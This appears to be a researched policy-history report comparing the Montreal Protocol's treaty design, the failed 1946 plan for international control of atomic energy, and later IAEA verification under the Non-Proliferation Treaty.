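Now suppose a trade ban also costs each country 1 for every country on the other side of it. If seven others have joined, an eighth country that joins gets a benefit of 8, pays 6 and loses 2 in trade with the two countries still outside, for a net of 0. If it stays out, it gets a benefit of 7 and loses 7 in trade, which is also a net of 0. If eight others have joined, a ninth country gets 2 by joining and 0 by staying out. Each remaining country therefore does better by joining once more than seven others have joined.

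| Others who have joined | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban | Join, with ban and fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −14 | 0 | −12 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The last column adds a fund that cuts the cost of joining from 6 to 4, which lowers the tipping point from seven others to six. In general, with *N* countries, joining pays once the number of others who have joined is greater than (*N* − 1)/2 + (*c* − *b*)/2*g*, where *c* is the cost of joining, *b* is the benefit to each country and *g* is the trade lost per country on the other side. With a weaker ban and without the fund, joining might never pay. If *g* were 0.5 instead of 1, the tipping point would be nine and a half others, but there are only nine.

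The top row of the table shows that the ban makes it even worse to join first, since a lone member would cut itself off from all nine other countries. Everybody staying out is therefore also a stable outcome, and somebody has to get the countries past the tipping point. The Protocol dealt with this by entering into force only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. In the game, an equivalent rule would be that the treaty starts only with nine members. A country could then sign early without risk, because the treaty would not take effect until eight others had joined.

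If nine countries are in and one stays out, the trade ban lowers each member's payoff by 1, so the members might prefer not to carry out their threat. Leakage gives them a reason to impose the ban. Manufacturers that have switched to more expensive chemicals don't want to compete with cheap imports made the old way, so they will lobby for the ban.

The ban's effect is hard to measure because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Barrett gives an example from ordinary trade law, in which the United States dropped its steel tariffs in 2003 shortly before the European Union was due to retaliate. The clearest case for the Protocol is South Korea. According to Duncan Brack's 1996 study of the treaty's trade rules, South Korea first expanded its CFC production for export, then joined when it saw that it would lose its Western markets.

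The ban was also relatively easy to enforce, since customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. The treaty's drafters had considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the members decided that the extension was not feasible.

### The Multilateral Fund

China and India did not join at first, despite the trade ban. Both had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so they had less to lose from it than South Korea did. Their governments argued that the industrialized countries had caused the damage and should pay for the alternatives.

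At the London meeting in 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund under Article 10 of the treaty. Industrialized countries pay into it, and it covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to work without CFCs, for example, the Fund can pay for the conversion but not for a larger factory. Its first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

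Developing and industrialized countries have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's Executive Committee, so donors cannot run it alone. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* lists the bodies that carry out the Fund's projects, including the World Bank and the UN's development, environment and industrial agencies.

The trade game represents the Fund as a drop in the cost of joining from 6 to 4. The game's ten countries are identical, so it has no source for that money. Real countries were very unequal, and those with the most to gain from a global phase-out were rich enough to pay others to take part. The sums were small by their standards. The order of events suggests that the ban was enough to bring in exporters such as South Korea, but not two of the countries that mattered most for future emissions, which joined only after money was offered.

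The Fund's budget will fall from $965 million for 2024–2026 to $695 million for 2027–2029. The members agreed on the new budget in Kigali, Rwanda, on November 7, 2026. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the other $335 million is carried over from earlier budgets. During the negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's technology panel had estimated developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for the same three years.

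The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, although it is little more than half of the panel's lower estimate. The large carryover partly supports the Secretariat's view, since it suggests that slow projects, as well as a lack of money, have held the Fund back. But if the panel's estimate is right, some developing countries will have to postpone work or pay for it themselves.

### Did cheap substitutes make it easy?

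How easy the chemicals were to replace depended on the use and the year. If replacement was easy, these arrangements may not have mattered much.

After the American ban of 1978, spray can manufacturers switched easily from CFCs to cheaper propellants such as butane and propane. But for most refrigerators, car air conditioners, insulating foams and electronics factories, no equally good replacement was on the market in 1986. DuPont, the American company that had commercialized CFCs and made about a quarter of the world's supply, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s and found promising ones, including a refrigerant called HFC-134a. It stopped most of this research around 1980 because the new chemicals would cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that without being forced to. In 1986 DuPont said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created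 a market for them.

DuPont's position changed in several steps. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health, then spent a decade arguing that the evidence fell short. In September 1986 it endorsed an international limit on the growth of CFCs. On March 4, 1988, six months after the signing in Montreal, its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 15 a panel of scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the populated northern latitudes as well as Antarctica. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

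Some historians suspect DuPont had a commercial motive. CFCs were a low-profit commodity that brought in about 2 percent of its revenue, and a company with a head start on patented, more expensive replacements could profit from a ban. That may explain why DuPont accepted international limits in 1986, since rules that applied only in America would have handed the market to its European competitors. It does not explain the timing in March 1988, because the evidence changed in those three weeks but the commercial prospects hardly did. However, the treaty was already going to halve the market, so giving up the rest cost DuPont much less than abandoning CFCs would have in 1985.

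The American government had its own reasons to want a treaty. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the Protocol's original cuts would be worth to the United States alone, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country carries out the Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Only the US cuts | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |

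The EPA estimated that the benefits were 170 times the costs. Nearly all of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future, so the estimate depends heavily on how the EPA valued a life and how much it discounted future benefits. But no reasonable change in those assumptions would make the costs exceed the benefits. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent, which made it unusually willing to lead.

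The United States still needed other countries to cut their CFCs. The EPA projected that American cuts alone would mostly delay the damage, with the world losing 49 percent of its ozone by 2100 instead of 50 percent. The agency also expected the United States to spend $21 billion on replacing half of its CFCs, which suggests that the substitutes were far from free, though cheap compared with the benefits.

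Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) makes the most developed case that regulation led companies to develop the substitutes. Parson argues that before 1987, companies had little reason to develop alternatives and good reason to keep quiet about any they had, because a known alternative made a ban more likely. Once cuts were certain, a firm that found a replacement could sell it, and a firm that depended on CFCs needed to find one before its supply ran out.

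The treaty's technology panel sped this up by bringing together engineers from the industries that used CFCs, who knew far more about what was possible than any government did. The engineers exchanged solutions and reported what they found. Member countries then used the report to set stricter limits, which gave companies a reason to look for more solutions.

The dates fit Parson's account well. In January 1988, four months after the signing, AT&T announced that a solvent made from citrus peel could replace CFCs in much of its electronics cleaning. Around the same time, competing chemical companies began sharing the cost of safety tests on the new refrigerants. In 1989 the panel concluded that eliminating at least 95 percent of CFCs by 2000 was technically feasible, although two years earlier negotiators had struggled to agree on a 50 percent cut. Electronics makers later found that they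 could save money by skipping the cleaning step for many products.

But regulation could not have produced substitutes from nothing. DuPont and others had already identified the main candidates in the 1970s, and bringing them to market took known chemistry and a few years of testing. Progress was slower where no good candidate existed. Aircraft still carry recycled halon in some of their fire extinguishers, more than thirty years after industrialized countries stopped producing it. So in 1987 cheap substitutes existed for one major use, and the rest had unfinished ones that companies could complete once the treaty gave them a reason to.

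Some of the substitutes caused new problems. HCFCs, the first generation, also destroy ozone, though much less of it. The treaty gives industrialized countries until 2030 to end the last uses. HFCs, the second generation, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brings HFCs under the Protocol and reduces them in stages.

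WMO reports that 164 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by September 2025, and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. The members could use the same schedules and fund against a problem that the Protocol was not designed to solve and had made worse.

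### The CFC-11 episode

The most serious known violation of the treaty involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. Every country was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas for decades, but without new production the leaks should have shrunk each year.

Scientists can estimate CFC-11 emissions without visiting a factory. Researchers at NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, collect air at remote sites around the world and measure how much of the gas it contains. Natural processes destroy about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. In round numbers, if the atmosphere holds 5 million tons, 100,000 tons should disappear in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tons, somebody must have released 60,000.

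In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions in 2014–2016 were about 13,000 tons a year, or 25 percent, higher than the average for 2002–2012. They concluded that somebody was probably making the chemical again, although governments had reported almost no production.

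Air from remote islands contains a mix of emissions from whole continents, so these samples could not show where the gas came from. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of Chinese industry. They combined the readings with weather models and traced an increase of about 7,000 tons a year to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody could say where the rest came from, because most of the world has no station close enough.

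In a separate investigation, the Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental group based in London, contacted factories directly and reported in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. The companies preferred it to the legal alternatives because it was cheaper and worked better.

China's government stayed in the treaty and did not dispute the measurements for long. It inspected foam producers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of their owners. Montzka and colleagues found in a second paper (2021) that global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tons, close to the average for 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. The researchers expected the episode to do only limited damage to the ozone layer as long as the decline lasted, although some of the illegal CFC-11 remains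 in building foam and will leak out over time.

The episode shows a weakness in the treaty's controls. Members report their own figures, no international inspectors visit plants, and China had officially stopped production with money from the Multilateral Fund. Illegal production apparently continued for at least five years before anyone outside noticed. A scientific monitoring program caught it, and would have measured the gas with or without the treaty. But the treaty turned the discovery into pressure on a particular government, which had the power to stop the producers. If the government had been behind the violation, air samples alone would probably not have been enough.

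A similar gap exists now for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas and a by-product of making other chemicals. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions would produce. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, members asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates, which come from the scientific panel's 2022 assessment.

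This trend is hard to judge from a single year. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as abundant in the air as they were in 2000.

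A loophole in the treaty may slow the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty's definition of production leaves out chemicals that factories use up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for products such as plastics. Later negotiators kept this exemption because they assumed that only 0.5 percent of feedstock would escape into the air. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that emissions from the exempt use are delaying the recovery. Together with debris from satellites and rockets, these emissions could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Members could tighten the exemption, but they would then have to regulate a growing industry that they have so far left alone.

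Monitoring has also become less secure. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing as the observation network shrinks. Delegates at the Kigali meeting discussed new stations in regions that have few, mostly in the Global South. They agreed that the gaps were important but did not agree on the arrangements for host countries, and they postponed the decision.

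## Why did international control of atomic energy fail?

The plan for international control that the United States proposed in 1946 would have required governments to give up more than the Montreal Protocol did, which covered a group of industrial chemicals. The United States would have given up a weapon it had used twice the year before, and the Soviet Union would have stopped trying to build one. Diplomats argued about the plan for years, but it had little chance of being adopted after the first six months.

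### From a secret to a United Nations commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for international control before anyone had built a bomb. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating, since an arms race was likely after the war. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised the US government that other countries could catch up within four years.

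After Hiroshima these ideas became official policy. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defense against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. The commission had 12 members. Its job was to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect countries that complied from those that cheated, but it could only make recommendations.

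The American government now needed a proposal. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to write one. They were David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory; and three company executives. They worked on it almost full time for more than seven weeks. Their proposal, published in March 1946, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

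### Why inspectors were not enough

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a ban on the bomb policed by inspectors would give no security as long as countries ran their own atomic industries. The consultants had begun with the idea of such a ban, like most people who had thought about controlling the bomb.

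International control was difficult because civilian and military atomic work share most of their steps. A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that factories separate from the common one. Both materials can also fuel power stations. An inspector who found a country making plutonium would therefore have learned very little about whether it intended to build a bomb, because it could be planning to use the plutonium for electricity.

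The consultants also doubted that inspection would work. A single plant for separating uranium-235 might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Talented engineers would not want the job, because their motive for doing it would be "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Every visit would also cast doubt on the host country's honesty, and the resulting suspicion could give countries a reason to start secret programs.

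### An owner instead of a policeman

The consultants proposed to transfer all dangerous work from countries to an international Atomic Development Authority. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved any of the three main problems of building a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and making the weapon.

| Only the Authority could do this | Countries and companies could do this under license |
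|---|---|
| Prospect for, mine and refine uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Use radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Separate uranium-235 | Run small research reactors |
| Run reactors that make plutonium, and extract it | Run power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Study atomic explosives | Do all other atomic research |

Under this division, inspectors would no longer have to guess at motives. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, whatever they say the uranium is for. The consultants called such a violation a "red light".

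The scheme looked practical because uranium seemed easy to monitor. No chain reaction can start without it, and geologists believed that rich deposits occurred only under very special conditions, so the Authority would have a limited area to watch. Turning ore into a bomb also required so many large and unusual plants that the consultants thought no country could hide them all.

The consultants wanted a violation to be visible early enough for other countries to respond. They estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. It could move faster by seizing one of the Authority's own plants, which no international guard could hold against the host country's army. The consultants therefore wanted plants and stockpiles spread across the world in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the plants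 on its territory, others could seize those on theirs and arm themselves at a similar speed.

This part of the plan was generous to the Soviet Union, which had no large atomic plants in 1946. The Authority might have built some there.

The plan's technical weak point was denaturing, which meant mixing in another form of the same element so that the fuel would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process, but only with a complex plant and a lot of skill. Other scientists soon criticized the idea. A State Department press release of April 9, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had convened leading scientists to review how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that later experience has not supported the idea. The error mattered because the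 consultants expected licensed power reactors to produce about half of all atomic power. Without reliable denaturing, much of the industry they had classed as safe could have been turned to making bombs more easily than they thought.

### Baruch's version

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on changes. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his June 14 speech to the commission, kept the Authority but left more room for private mining and refining. It also added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work.

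The most contentious change was Baruch's proposal to remove the UN Security Council veto in cases where a country had broken its atomic promises. Five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, hold this veto, and each can use it to block action by the Council. The argument for this change was that there would be little time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

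The commission received the speech warmly, but many delegates criticized the veto proposal in private, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Some Americans thought the proposal was pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the United Nations would collapse anyway. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, added that the other countries would then be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war.

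This criticism seems right, and the demand made agreement harder. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection there. Baruch also stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise later.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy all existing ones within three months of taking effect. Violations would count as crimes against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law, and the veto would stay.

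Gromyko wanted governments to consider how to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. He later rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

The American ambassador reported in a telegram that on June 21 Soviet newspapers printed most of Gromyko's speech but had not yet described Baruch's proposal (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). Historians generally think Moscow did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's counter-proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as propaganda, and perhaps also a way to learn about the American program.

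### The sequencing problem

On paper, both proposals would have ended with no country owning atomic weapons. The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk.

| | First major step | Position if the deal then collapses |
|---|---|---|
| American proposal | The Authority surveys the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's | The United States still has its bombs and factories, and now knows where Soviet uranium is |
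| Soviet proposal | The United States destroys its bombs | The United States has no bombs, though it could make more, and nobody has checked what the Soviet Union is building |

Wallace compared the order of steps in the American plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The Soviet Union was supposed to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

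Baruch gets much of the blame for this, but Barnard and his fellow consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first task. They assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". Acheson's committee added in its cover letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at any particular date. Those assurances helped make the plan acceptable in Washington but also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse it.

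Governments that distrust each other can sometimes trade small concessions step by step, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. That was difficult here because once a country reveals the location of a secret plant, it cannot make it secret again. The Soviet Union had reason to worry about such disclosures. American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favored using force to stop it from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war. American planners had great trouble choosing targets because they knew so little about Soviet industry, and inspectors could have given them that information.

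The United States also had reason to hide how few atomic bombs it had. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. A full inventory would have shown the Soviet government how weak the American threat was.

Verification would have exposed each side to the other. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. This is a stronger objection than the usual complaint about Baruch's tactics, because a more skillful negotiator would have faced the same problem.

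### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

Documents from Stalin's personal archive show how the Soviet position shifted during the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes a letter of October 12 from Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation. Skobel'tsyn complained that the delegation's "passive defense" made the country look opposed to any checking. On October 28 Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". The next day his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations as a way to keep the American monopoly.

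In November Molotov suggested adding special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed within two days. The concession was limited because the new bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, and the commission's report largely followed the American plan. A clause quoted in a New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, would have stopped any government from using a veto to obstruct inspection. According to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Atomic Energy Commission itself would have decided when each stage of the transition was complete.

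At the end of December, ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority had won very little, because the report went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could stop the plan. The vote also showed that the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in such a body, which is why it would not trust one to decide when the United States had to disarm. Skobel'tsyn had predicted that any controlling organization would be "in reality, probably… American".

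The talks continued without much purpose. In June 1947 Gromyko presented a more detailed Soviet plan, which Time described as "cut from old cloth". By then even Oppenheimer had given up and asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the negotiations. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records that the commission's third report reached the council in mid-1948. That November, a draft instruction for Soviet diplomats still called a proposed quota system for atomic production useless unless countries prohibited atomic weapons.

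The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952 (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, 2026). Also in 1952, Britain tested its first bomb and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. A much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957.

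### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

Stalin probably did not want international control of atomic energy. He ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, four months before agreeing to the UN commission, and he opposed letting in foreign inspectors. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but cautions that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly on the bomb, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal helped do that.

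Gromyko was blunter forty years later, saying he was "certain that Stalin would not have given up" building a bomb. But he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin may therefore have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, or he may have wanted it because they would keep theirs. Nobody tested which was true by offering early American disarmament in exchange for inspection.

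### Was the American offer sincere?

The consultants almost certainly meant what they wrote, but the government was less committed. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to further concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades without one. The historian Shane Maddock goes further, suggesting that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy.

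Insincerity and poor design explain why the talks were bitter, but they explain less well why the talks failed. A fairer timetable and no dispute over the veto would have removed two Soviet objections, but international control would still have required foreign officials to search the Soviet Union for uranium.

### Did secrecy do the damage?

Scientists were involved at the start despite the secrecy. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants nuclear physics and drafted much of their report. But scientists lost most of their influence after Truman appointed Baruch, and they were also busy with a separate fight in Congress over military control of atomic energy at home.

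Secrecy did more harm by distorting the American estimate of how long the monopoly would last. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. Part of Groves's confidence came from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed to control 97 percent of world uranium output, a figure few others knew enough to question. Truman believed him, so he expected a long monopoly and had little reason to make painful concessions to avoid an arms race.

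Fear of losing the "atomic secret" also turned the public against cooperation. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans already opposed sharing the secret with other countries, although 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring caused a sharp drop in support for international control.

This explanation applies only to the American side. Stalin had spies inside the bomb project and did not need Groves's forecasts to decide what to do.

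### Was the bomb too valuable to give up?

The bomb's value explains more of the evidence, because it applies to both governments. The United States was sending its soldiers home and could not have defended Western Europe against a Soviet invasion with the forces that remained. Many officials saw the bomb as a way to make up for this, and as a source of diplomatic power. The Soviet Union would have had to trust a rival that had already used the bomb if it agreed not to build its own. The bomb's value also made the sequencing problem worse, since even a short period of weakness could be disastrous.

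But a weapon's value depends partly on how long its owner expects to be the only one with it. The consultants wrote that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. On that view, the United States was giving up a temporary lead, which was worth much less than the permanent advantage some officials imagined.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better-informed policymaking would have changed the result. That would have taken something much larger, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. They also caution that a single case can't show how much each cause contributed. Still, the bomb's value and the order of disarmament, which were obstacles for both governments, seem more important than Baruch's personality or any one clause.

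### What was missing in 1946

The clearest difference from planetary defense is that the threat was a weapon. A nuclear war would have endangered both countries, but owning the bomb gave a country an advantage over its rival. The consultants hoped to end this rivalry by giving the dangerous materials to a common owner. But the two countries would first have had to trust each other enough to create that owner.

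The consultants tried to provide substitutes for dangerous materials in civilian uses. Countries would have had denatured fuel for reactors and radioactive materials for hospitals, so they could have had most of the benefits of atomic energy without making plutonium. The bomb's military role was harder to replace. A large army could have helped to defend Western Europe, but American voters had just demanded that their troops come home.

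The plan was also supposed to fill a gap in monitoring. In 1946 nobody could detect a hidden uranium mine from air samples, the way scientists later detected illegal CFC-11, so the Authority would have had to send geologists into every country. Air monitoring came later, when American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test of 1949, but by then the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Many American policymakers had opposed even this detection program because they were so sure of their country's lead.

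The plan also included rewards and penalties, but neither was convincing. The main reward was atomic power, and the consultants did not expect the Authority to have enough fuel for licensed power reactors for several years. Baruch left the exact penalties to negotiation, but any punishment strong enough to matter to a great power that had seized an atomic plant risked a war. By contrast, the members of the Montreal Protocol could restrict Russia's exports when it fell behind on phasing out CFCs.

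## Why did some later weapons treaties hold better than others?

After international ownership of atomic energy proved impossible, governments agreed to three treaties under which countries kept their own reactors, laboratories and chemical plants but promised not to make certain weapons with them. All three are still in force, but their results differ widely, partly because some let outsiders check more than others do.

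| Treaty | In force since | What members give up | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | Nuclear weapons, for all but five members | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1975 | Biological weapons | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1997 | Chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

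### The nuclear bargain

The IAEA's job is to spread civilian nuclear technology and make sure countries do not use it for weapons. Most of its inspection work comes from the NPT. That treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

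The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on this because it took nothing from either of them. Both already had the bomb, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting it.

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Only the Council can impose UN sanctions or authorize force, and each of the five recognized nuclear powers can veto either.

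### Counting the material

The IAEA's basic method is material accounting. A country divides its nuclear industry into areas and records all the uranium and plutonium that enters or leaves each one. From time to time the plant's operator measures what is actually there, and inspectors compare the result with the records:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 220 left. If it has only 212, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Inspectors check the operator's figures by weighing containers and taking samples themselves, then use seals and cameras to make sure nobody touches what they have measured.

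Measurement error limits this method at the largest plants. If a factory processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors there have to rely more on cameras and frequent checks.

A bigger weakness is that the accounts cover only the material a country declares. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly found its declared fuel in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, some of it at a research center the IAEA had been visiting. Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon. Iraq hid parts of the program and most of its biological weapons work for several more years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

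In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger set of rules, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, from uranium mines to factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, which are very hard to clean away. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so the countries that cause the most concern can decline it.

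The inspectors did better in North Korea, although the outcome was worse. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, which any member can do on three months' notice. It suspended that decision and made a deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed and North Korea left in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had known about the cheating for more than a decade, but they had no good way to stop it. Using force would have put Seoul at risk, because the city is within range of North Korean artillery.

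The NPT has nonetheless coincided with much less proliferation than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining. The treaty was not the only cause, since many countries never wanted a bomb, and American protection gave allies such as Japan less reason to build one. But inspections probably made restraint easier by giving countries evidence that their neighbors weren't building bombs either.

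### The nuclear treaty under strain

Iran is now the hardest case for the IAEA. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there. The resulting dispute led to UN sanctions and then, in 2015, to a deal that limited Iran's program and expanded inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran still complied at first, according to IAEA reports, but did so less as American sanctions tightened.

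On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of the visit, and the United States later joined. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for. In the quarter before the agency's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

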